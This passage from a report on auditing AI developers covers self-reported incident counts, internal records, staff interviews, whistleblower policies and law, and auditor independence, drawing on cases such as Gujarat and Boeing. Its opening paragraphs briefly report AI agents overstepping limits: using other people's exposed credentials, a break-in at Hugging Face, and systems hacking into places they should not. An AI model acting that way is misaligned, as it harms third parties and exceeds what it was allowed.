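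International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. One of the 80 might be an agent that visited a forbidden web page for a minute. California also says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

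On 28 July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed credentials, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Neither statement necessarily conflicts with the later total, because losing control of an agent is a broader category than using other people's credentials, and OpenAI's review was still under way. An auditor would need the list of cases behind the total to test these statements. The list should show when each event happened, when staff first recorded it, how they classified it, which outside parties it affected, and when OpenAI told them. The auditor could then match the list against the affected websites' logs and count how many cases OpenAI already knew about on 28 July.

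A high count also shouldn't make OpenAI look worse than companies that have given no count. Anthropic and Meta have each said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and other developers may have had similar incidents and said nothing. Most such incidents would fall outside California's definition, so a developer could lawfully leave dozens of them unreported.

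## Using staff reports and internal records

Outside records, such as another company's logs, can reveal an incident that an operator failed to report, but they rarely reveal a poor decision. If a tester thought a test was too weak, or a manager softened a sentence before publication, the evidence is in the operator's messages and drafts and in the memories of the people involved. To find it, an auditor has to read internal records and talk to staff, who may have good reasons to keep quiet.

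### Anthropic's review of its own first year

Anthropic's October 2024 account of its lapses in following its safety framework is a useful example because the company found them by looking at its own records. The table shows where the evidence for each lapse would have been.

| Shortfall | Evidence inside the company | Could an outsider have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days late | Dates in the test logs | Only if Anthropic had published the dates |
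| Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy | The list of tasks they ran | Only if Anthropic had published the list, for comparison with the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | An internal Capability Report, which disclosed the gaps | Only with a detailed account of the method |
| Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Design notes, and the staff who wrote the tests | No, because a score doesn't show what a test was designed to establish |

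Publishing a few dates and a task list would have exposed the first two. The third was already in an internal report, where anyone with access could have found it. An auditor would probably have had to ask somebody to learn that Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions for the safety margin because its techniques couldn't give confident ones.

All four are departures from procedure, which staff can find by comparing what they did with the written procedure. None of them concerns whether Anthropic was right to place a model below a threshold. Anthropic also assessed the lapses itself and found that each posed minimal risk. It attributed the three-day delay to staff improving their elicitation. That may well be true, and an auditor could check it by comparing the test setup at the deadline with the one staff finally used.

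### Comparing internal records

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources by sensitivity. Board minutes and staff interviews are moderately confidential, while message threads, test results and system logs are highly so. They warn that organisation charts and minutes alone won't show whether daily practice has drifted from the policy. The auditor therefore needs some of the sensitive material, but can limit the request to what bears on one decision.

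The auditor can compare the test logs with the published results. Tracing each published score back to the run that produced it catches mistaken figures, and checking each logged run against the publication finds runs that the company left out. The log should come from the system that schedules jobs on the company's computers, because that system records every run automatically, while a spreadsheet of results contains only what staff chose to enter.

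The auditor compares successive drafts of the risk report and marks each place where a statement about risk became more confident, such as "we cannot rule this out" becoming "we consider this unlikely". The auditor then looks for a new result, dated between the two drafts, that may justify the change. If there is none, the auditor asks who made the change and why. Many changes will have innocent explanations, because early drafts contain errors and security staff remove details that could help attackers. METR made a similar comparison when it checked Anthropic's summary of the Opus 4.6 staff survey against the answers.

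The auditor should select meetings from the calendar, since the file of minutes omits any meeting that nobody minuted. A single release decision may involve few enough meetings for the auditor to read all their records. For a year of decisions, a random sample is enough. If an objection was dropped without an answer in one meeting out of ten, a sample of 22 meetings has about a 90% chance of including at least one such meeting (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90).

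The auditor then lists every objection in the minutes, messages and draft comments, and checks whether each was answered with evidence or overruled by a named person who gave a reason. The auditor is looking for objections that stop appearing without either outcome. Leaders are entitled to overrule their staff, and a company that argues openly will have plenty of overruled objections. The auditor also asks about any close decision with no written objections, because staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace, as Homewood and colleagues point out.

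### Interviewing staff about one release decision

Interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they hadn't shared with upper management. Employees are more likely to disclose such problems if the auditor chooses whom to interview, meets them alone and starts with the junior staff who ran the tests. The junior staff's answers also give the auditor specific facts to raise with senior managers later.

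For the release of one AI model, a short list might look like this:

| Person | What to ask | Record to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who ran the threshold tests | Which runs did you leave out? What would have raised the score? | Job scheduler log |
| A member of the team that criticised the risk report | Which of your objections got no answer? | Comments on the drafts |
| The main author of the report | What changed after senior managers read it? | Version history |
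| An engineer who built the safeguards | What wasn't ready on release day? | Open tickets on that date |
| An outside tester | Did the company's summary match your findings? | The tester's report as first sent |
| The person who signed the determination | What result would have led you to the opposite decision? | The signed determination and the papers attached to it |
| A board member | What did managers tell you about the uncertainty? | Board papers and minutes |

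The auditor should also interview anyone who left the testing or safeguards team shortly before the release. Their departure may have had nothing to do with the release, but they may talk more freely than current employees.

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only three people ran the biology tests, even an anonymous quotation will identify the source. Auditors can protect sources better by asking each person which document would confirm their account and citing only that document. Interviewing the whole team also helps, because managers then can't easily tell who raised a point.

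### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Auditors can't rely on finding everything themselves. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought it to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower.

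| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Employees are good at uncovering problems because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while an outsider has to search for it. The true share of problems they uncover may be higher, since a case credited to a journalist or regulator could have started with a secret tip from an employee.

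Money also seems to matter. Under US law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These cases are common in healthcare, where employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after controlling for other differences between industries. By contrast, the study found no evidence that the legal protection for whistleblowers introduced in 2002 had any effect. The share of frauds uncovered by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard that year gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

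In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee didn't come forward by name. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged having lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up. The 82% figure comes from at most about 20 cases and relies on the employees' own accounts, but it is high enough to explain why others would stay silent.

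These results apply only partly to missed thresholds. Somebody inside a company usually knows when its figures are fraudulent, but when a company misjudges a threshold, everyone may sincerely agree with the mistake. Staff at Davis-Besse who thought the boric acid did little harm had nothing to report. Staff reports help auditors find disagreements that managers ignored, but auditors need repeat measurements to find errors that the whole team shares.

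### How the NRC handles workers' allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal system for complaints from people who work at the sites it regulates. It received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Staff split each allegation into separate concerns, typically one to three, and evaluate them. The agency's Office of Investigations can take up any concern that suggests someone deliberately broke the rules.

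The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, and between 18% and 26% in each of the past five years. It also reviews sites where people on site make many allegations, because a high number can mean that workers no longer trust their employer to listen. In 2024 it looked closely at St. Lucie and Quad Cities. It confirmed that St. Lucie's operations department had a "chilled work environment", meaning that several people there believed management was discouraging or suppressing safety concerns. A low number is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a plant is well run or that its workers are afraid to raise concerns.

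For claims of retaliation, the NRC first asks whether the worker's account suggests four things:

1. The worker did something the law protects, such as raising a safety concern.
2. The employer took action against the worker.
3. The people responsible knew about the concern.
4. The concern was at least part of the reason for the action.

In 2024, 41% of the reactor claims passed this test. Workers whose claims pass can choose mediation or an investigation, which may take up to a year. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 claims, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the claims that had passed and closed, 83% closed because the worker withdrew. A worker may withdraw for good reasons, such as a new job, but the NRC then never decides whether the employer retaliated.

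The NRC (2025) publishes monthly figures for allegations received, open and substantiated, and its *Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists by site the allegations that led to regulatory action. An outsider can therefore see where workers' complaints have proved right without learning who made them.

### What AI developers offer their staff

Anthropic has a policy specifically for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released an updated version internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, described how the first public version worked. Together with the 2026 changes, the process runs roughly as follows:

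1. A member of staff who isn't sure whether something breaks the policy can make an informal inquiry. Anthropic added this step in 2026.
2. Anyone who suspects a breach can report it, anonymously if they wish, through a commercial service called NAVEX. The 2026 version added further channels.
3. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer.
4. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible non-compliance.

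The informal step should encourage people to ask, but an employee who hears that something isn't a breach may never report it. An auditor should ask whether Anthropic logs these inquiries and the answers. The weakness of the third step is that the officer also approves releases, so a complaint about a release could reach the person who approved it. The auditor should find out who handles a report about that officer, and test the route with a past case if there is one. Outside testing organisations, which may see problems that employees miss, also appear to be able to use the channel. Other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public when AIWI wrote.

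OpenAI's policy has a wider scope. Under its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), staff may report non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, and can do so anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, which includes intentional violations of AI safety policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee normally gets an update within 30 days.

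If OpenAI classes the report as an "AI safety concern", the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review, which it describes as "not considered a formal investigation". An honest misjudgement about a threshold would probably get this weaker process. There is a case for this, since scientists often disagree about risk and a disciplinary inquiry into each disagreement would discourage debate. But an auditor should read the closed safety concerns as well as the investigations, and check whether anyone compared the decision with the framework's text.

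AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind that any frontier AI company had published, and found that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still offers no appeal to an employee who disagrees with the outcome.

Google DeepMind has not published its own whistleblowing policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google's general code of conduct describes reporting channels and promises no retaliation, for both employees and the extended workforce. Google gave the institute more detail in a survey, including investigation procedures and timeframes, but didn't explain why it keeps the policy private. The private policy could be as good as OpenAI's. Staff deciding whether to speak up can read it, but outside testers and prospective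 employees can't compare it with other companies' policies.

### Legal protection in California and the EU

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it forbids contracts that prevent such reports. The Act also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so if these staff reasonably believe that their company ignored a threshold in its framework, they are protected if they report it.

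The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase, but California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of the Act. Contractors have neither protection. A California Assembly analysis records that legislators removed them from the bill, although developers often use contractors to test models.

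Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing. OpenAI may do both anyway, and an auditor could check this using the dates of the messages and the board papers.

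In court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too small. The maximum is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large developer. The threat of an employee lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

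SB 53 protects staff who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not those who report to a private auditor. An employee who confides in an auditor may have to rely on the company's own promises for protection.

The EU protects more people. Koivula and Koch explain that its Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and that since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report inside the company, to an authority or, in limited circumstances, to the public. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives them a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter because investigators nearly always have more questions. But AIWI notes that the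 protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could use the inbox but would have to rely on US law for protection.

### Retaliation, confidentiality agreements and legal privilege

Most people who report a problem try their employer first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of those who received the agency's whistleblower awards had done so. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most people report internally, most retaliation cases will involve them. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting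 is still sensible.

Pay can keep people quiet too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, and note that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could act as a shared reward. They suggest bonuses for compliance. But a bonus for a clean record could give staff another reason to stay quiet, so it would be better to reward those who raise problems.

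In 2024, OpenAI staff told the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements could have penalised them for raising concerns with federal regulators and had required them to waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. That year, 13 current and former employees of AI companies also published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reports. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. OpenAI published its first whistleblower policy in October 2024, and its current one tells staff that they may report to an outside authority without notifying the company.

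A confidentiality agreement can make staff hesitate to talk to an auditor even if nobody could enforce it. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers explain exactly what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should share with reviewers. An auditor can ask managers for this explanation in writing before the first interview. The letter should release staff from confidentiality for the purposes of the audit and promise not to retaliate against anyone for answering. It should also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Each interviewee should get a copy.

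Legal privilege keeps communications between a company and its lawyers confidential. Homewood and colleagues count this as an advantage of using a law firm as the reviewer, because a company may look harder for problems if opponents can't use the findings in court. But privilege can also hide those findings from a regulator. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming privilege over discussions of an employee's report, which could deprive that employee of evidence in a retaliation case.

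Legal privilege generally protects what people told their lawyers, not the underlying facts. A company can withhold a lawyer's memo about a late test, but the log that shows when the test ran doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. The auditor should therefore ask for original records before asking for anyone's analysis of them. If the company withholds a document, the auditor should request its date, author, recipients and general subject, and list the document in the audit report as unseen evidence.

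## Choosing an auditor who can report a failure

An auditor who finds a failure still has to report it, which is hard if the operator chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Yet this is the normal arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited company doesn't hire its own auditor. They ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what happens when the company doesn't choose its auditor.

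### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant usually hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The written rules look strict. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose its certificate.

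Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that taking and analysing all the readings at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably leaving out some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

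1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

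Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported 29 percentage points more. The gap was larger for particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit and the colleges found 41%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Analysts look for this kind of pile-up in reported figures, and here the independent measurements confirmed that the readings were false.

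The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that didn't choose or pay them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the result. This suggests that the terms of the job matter at least as much as the firm's reputation when choosing an auditor.

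A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

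The researchers introduced the four changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The changes also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the readings, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. A regulator who copied only one of the changes therefore shouldn't expect an 80% improvement. Only the accuracy pay began later than the rest. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as that pay started, which suggests that it helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

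The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short time and that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Auditors' training and who pays them

Payment had a smaller effect in a study of factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers, all carried out by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

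| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included somebody who had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses in auditing | About one more violation |
| The team had more graduate education | No significant difference |
| The team was all female, compared with all male | 6% more |
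| The team was mixed, compared with all male | 7% more |

Nobody re-checked these factories, so a higher count doesn't prove that an audit was more accurate. But the study compared audits of the same supplier, which removes the effect of lasting differences between good and bad factories. The auditing company also assigned its staff mainly by language and availability.

The much larger effect in Gujarat is unsurprising, because the study there changed four things at once, in a market where regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. In the supply-chain study only the payer differed, and the brands had their own reasons to want accurate reports. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an early account of the research, treats the findings as support for rotating auditors and for not letting the audited organisation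 pay them.

The case for frequent rotation is weaker for AI developers. A 4% drop in reported violations is small, and a new auditor might need months to understand how a developer tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn about a complicated client. The training result may be more useful, because it suggests that AI specialists with no auditing experience need audit training, even if they have good degrees.

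### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019 a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. Four months earlier, the Brazilian unit of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

Engineers measure a dam's stability with a factor of safety, which is the strength holding a slope in place divided by the load pushing it to slide. At 1.0 the slope is about to fail. The failure that worried engineers most was one in which waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for this kind of failure and signed the declaration, even though the expected minimum was 1.3.

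TÜV SÜD knew about the shortfall. In May 2018 one of its engineers wrote in an email that the dam would probably miss the minimum safety factor of 1.3 and that, strictly, the firm couldn't sign if it did. He expected the mine's owner, Vale, to press the firm to sign anyway. Vale had hired TÜV SÜD to certify the dam and also gave it other consulting work, so refusing would have put more than one fee at risk, as well as stopping work at the mine. Brazilian prosecutors later alleged that Vale rewarded consultants who accepted low safety factors and dropped those who didn't. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

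Commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation. The 1.3 minimum came from expert practice rather than a fixed legal limit, so an engineer could argue for a lower one. But that made the certifier's independence more important, because the person deciding whether 1.09 was enough worked for a firm that wanted to keep Vale as a client. If the law had fixed the minimum and required certifiers to send their calculations straight to the mining authority, an official could have seen the problem by comparing two numbers.

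### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these delegates acted for the FAA and had ample expertise and access, but Boeing selected, paid and managed them.

The FAA delegated most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but it didn't send the FAA a revised safety assessment. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

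A US House committee that investigated the crashes found several occasions on which delegates had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed to this. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software misfired, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Delegates knew about this, but the FAA didn't learn of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

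The FAA had used delegates for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system in 2020, but gave the FAA the power to approve individual delegates and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. The people who best understand an AI model usually work for the company that built it, so a regulator that relies on them also has to protect them from their managers.

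### Who could audit an AI developer

Homewood and colleagues (2025) compare six kinds of organisation that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The table gives three of their five criteria.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
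| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of the six scores high on all three, so the paper favours combinations, such as an accounting firm that leads the review and hires an evaluation firm as a subcontractor. Having one firm in charge makes it clear who is responsible for the findings. Some of the ratings are out of date, because METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and investigated an incident at OpenAI, although most of that work assessed risk rather than compliance with a written policy.

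The paper sorts the information a reviewer could see into four levels. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes process documents and internal reports. Operational information comes from interviews, emails and watching people work. Technical information includes test results, system logs and access to the models.

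An auditor checking a threshold needs technical-level access, because only the test logs would show whether staff had left out the highest score.

### Three packages of review

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages and note that a company could mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
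| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four levels |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A detailed list of specific checks |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Shared privately | Nothing | The summary, with selected customers and authorities | Detailed results, with the same groups |
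| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for a first review. The minimalist one would be of little use to an outsider. A company could choose a quiet month, show the reviewer its organisation chart and announce that a review had taken place, without publishing the result.

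Even an annual review may come too late. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026, and a yearly review would have examined at least some of those decisions after the release. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by events such as a planned release or a serious incident. They point out that staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, and this helps most just before a release. Companies would resist a review at that point because it could delay the launch. One compromise would be an annual review of the whole framework, plus a short review of the threshold determination whenever a model comes close.

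The paper considers who should do the review, what they should see and how much to publish, but in all three packages the company still hires the reviewer and can replace them. It warns that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. Its remedies are mostly to choose a reputable firm and not to buy other services from it. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that these remedies are not enough.

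### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further on independence, calling for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but doesn't choose one.

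Its main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all developers of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
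| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale is useful because two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. At AAL-1, "we found no breach" might mean only that the records the company supplied didn't contain one. Of the six kinds of quiet failure, an auditor at that level would be most likely to catch a late test or a missing report, and unlikely to catch a test that staff ran and then left out.

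No auditor can yet rule out deception completely, but many quiet failures involve no deception. Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024, for example, was recorded in its own test logs. An AAL-2 audit would probably be enough to find most failures of that kind.

### What Anthropic and G42 have committed to

Anthropic and G42 have both promised outside compliance reviews, and Anthropic retained that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, requires a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, and no result appears to be public. The only published review of Anthropic's compliance seems to be the one it conducted itself in 2024 and summarised in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling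 Policy*.

The policy also provides for outside experts to review Anthropic's Risk Reports. This is closer to an adequacy review, since the experts assess the reasoning, the overall level of risk and whether the redactions were reasonable. It is mandatory only when two conditions are both true:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research.
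2. The public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

The duty to bring in an outsider therefore also takes effect at a threshold, and Anthropic decides whether it has met the first condition. The second condition, that the redactions are significant, is harder to avoid because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare it met. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object.

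In November, Anthropic announced that the company had met the research threshold but its newest released model hadn't. This makes the first condition hard to apply, because the policy refers to a model that crosses the threshold. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could accept that it has crossed the threshold as a company and still not be required to get an outside review. An auditor should ask Anthropic for its interpretation in writing before the next Risk Report, which is due by February 2027.

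The Trust can partly close this gap by requesting an outside review whether or not the two conditions are met, though the review may be private. Its power to approve the reviewers is a step towards the independent assignment in Gujarat, but that power doesn't cover whoever carries out the yearly compliance check. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with it and similar companies. A reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, has 30 days to comment, and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

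The outside reviews so far, by METR and MCNAIR, have covered Anthropic's risk assessments. In October, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, in another review, had questioned the Risk Report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. These reviews show that outsiders can publish criticism of Anthropic and be invited back, but the reviewers did not check whether the company had followed its procedures.

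A compliance review can also only hold a company to what its policy requires. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the February version a plan of action that rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. This description is a little harsh on the procedural clauses, many of which have dates and named officers, but it is fair about the safeguards. An auditor could give Anthropic a perfect score for procedure in a year when the company weakened every safeguard, as long as it published the changes on time.

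### METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond what its policy requires. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

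This gives METR much of the access that Boeing's delegates had, without making Anthropic its employer. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it free use of their models. It still needs access from developers, who can withdraw it as easily as a plant in Gujarat could change its auditor. Concern about future cooperation had already affected some of the drafting in the OpenAI investigation. A contract that guaranteed METR's access for several years, whatever it published, would reduce this pressure.

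Redactions can also matter more than they appear to. In METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. An auditor should be free to state what kind of information was redacted and whether it would change a reader's conclusion.

Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, including Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic will sort evaluators into three tiers, which differ in how much evaluators can see and whether they need permission to publish. An evaluator who needs permission may still help Anthropic improve its models, but the public can't assume that the evaluator found no problems just because it reported none.

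An audit team's size also limits what it can examine. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but six people could thoroughly examine one borderline threshold determination, including the logs, drafts and interviews. That may be a better use of their time than reading a little of everything.

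### Applying the Gujarat changes to AI developers

A regulator could adapt all four of the Gujarat changes, though not easily.

| Change in Gujarat | Version for AI developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the auditor from a list of qualified organisations | The list would be short, and some organisations on it would have conflicts |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund, which pays auditors a fixed fee | A law would probably have to create the fund |
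| Re-checks | A second team repeats part of the audit | The developer has to give two teams access |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more if the re-check confirms their findings | Many findings are judgements, with no reading to compare |

California's planned register of AI auditors could be used to assign auditors at random. Paying auditors for accuracy looks the least promising, because two auditors who expect their answers to be compared might both give the safest one. It could still work for facts such as dates, missing test runs and late reports.

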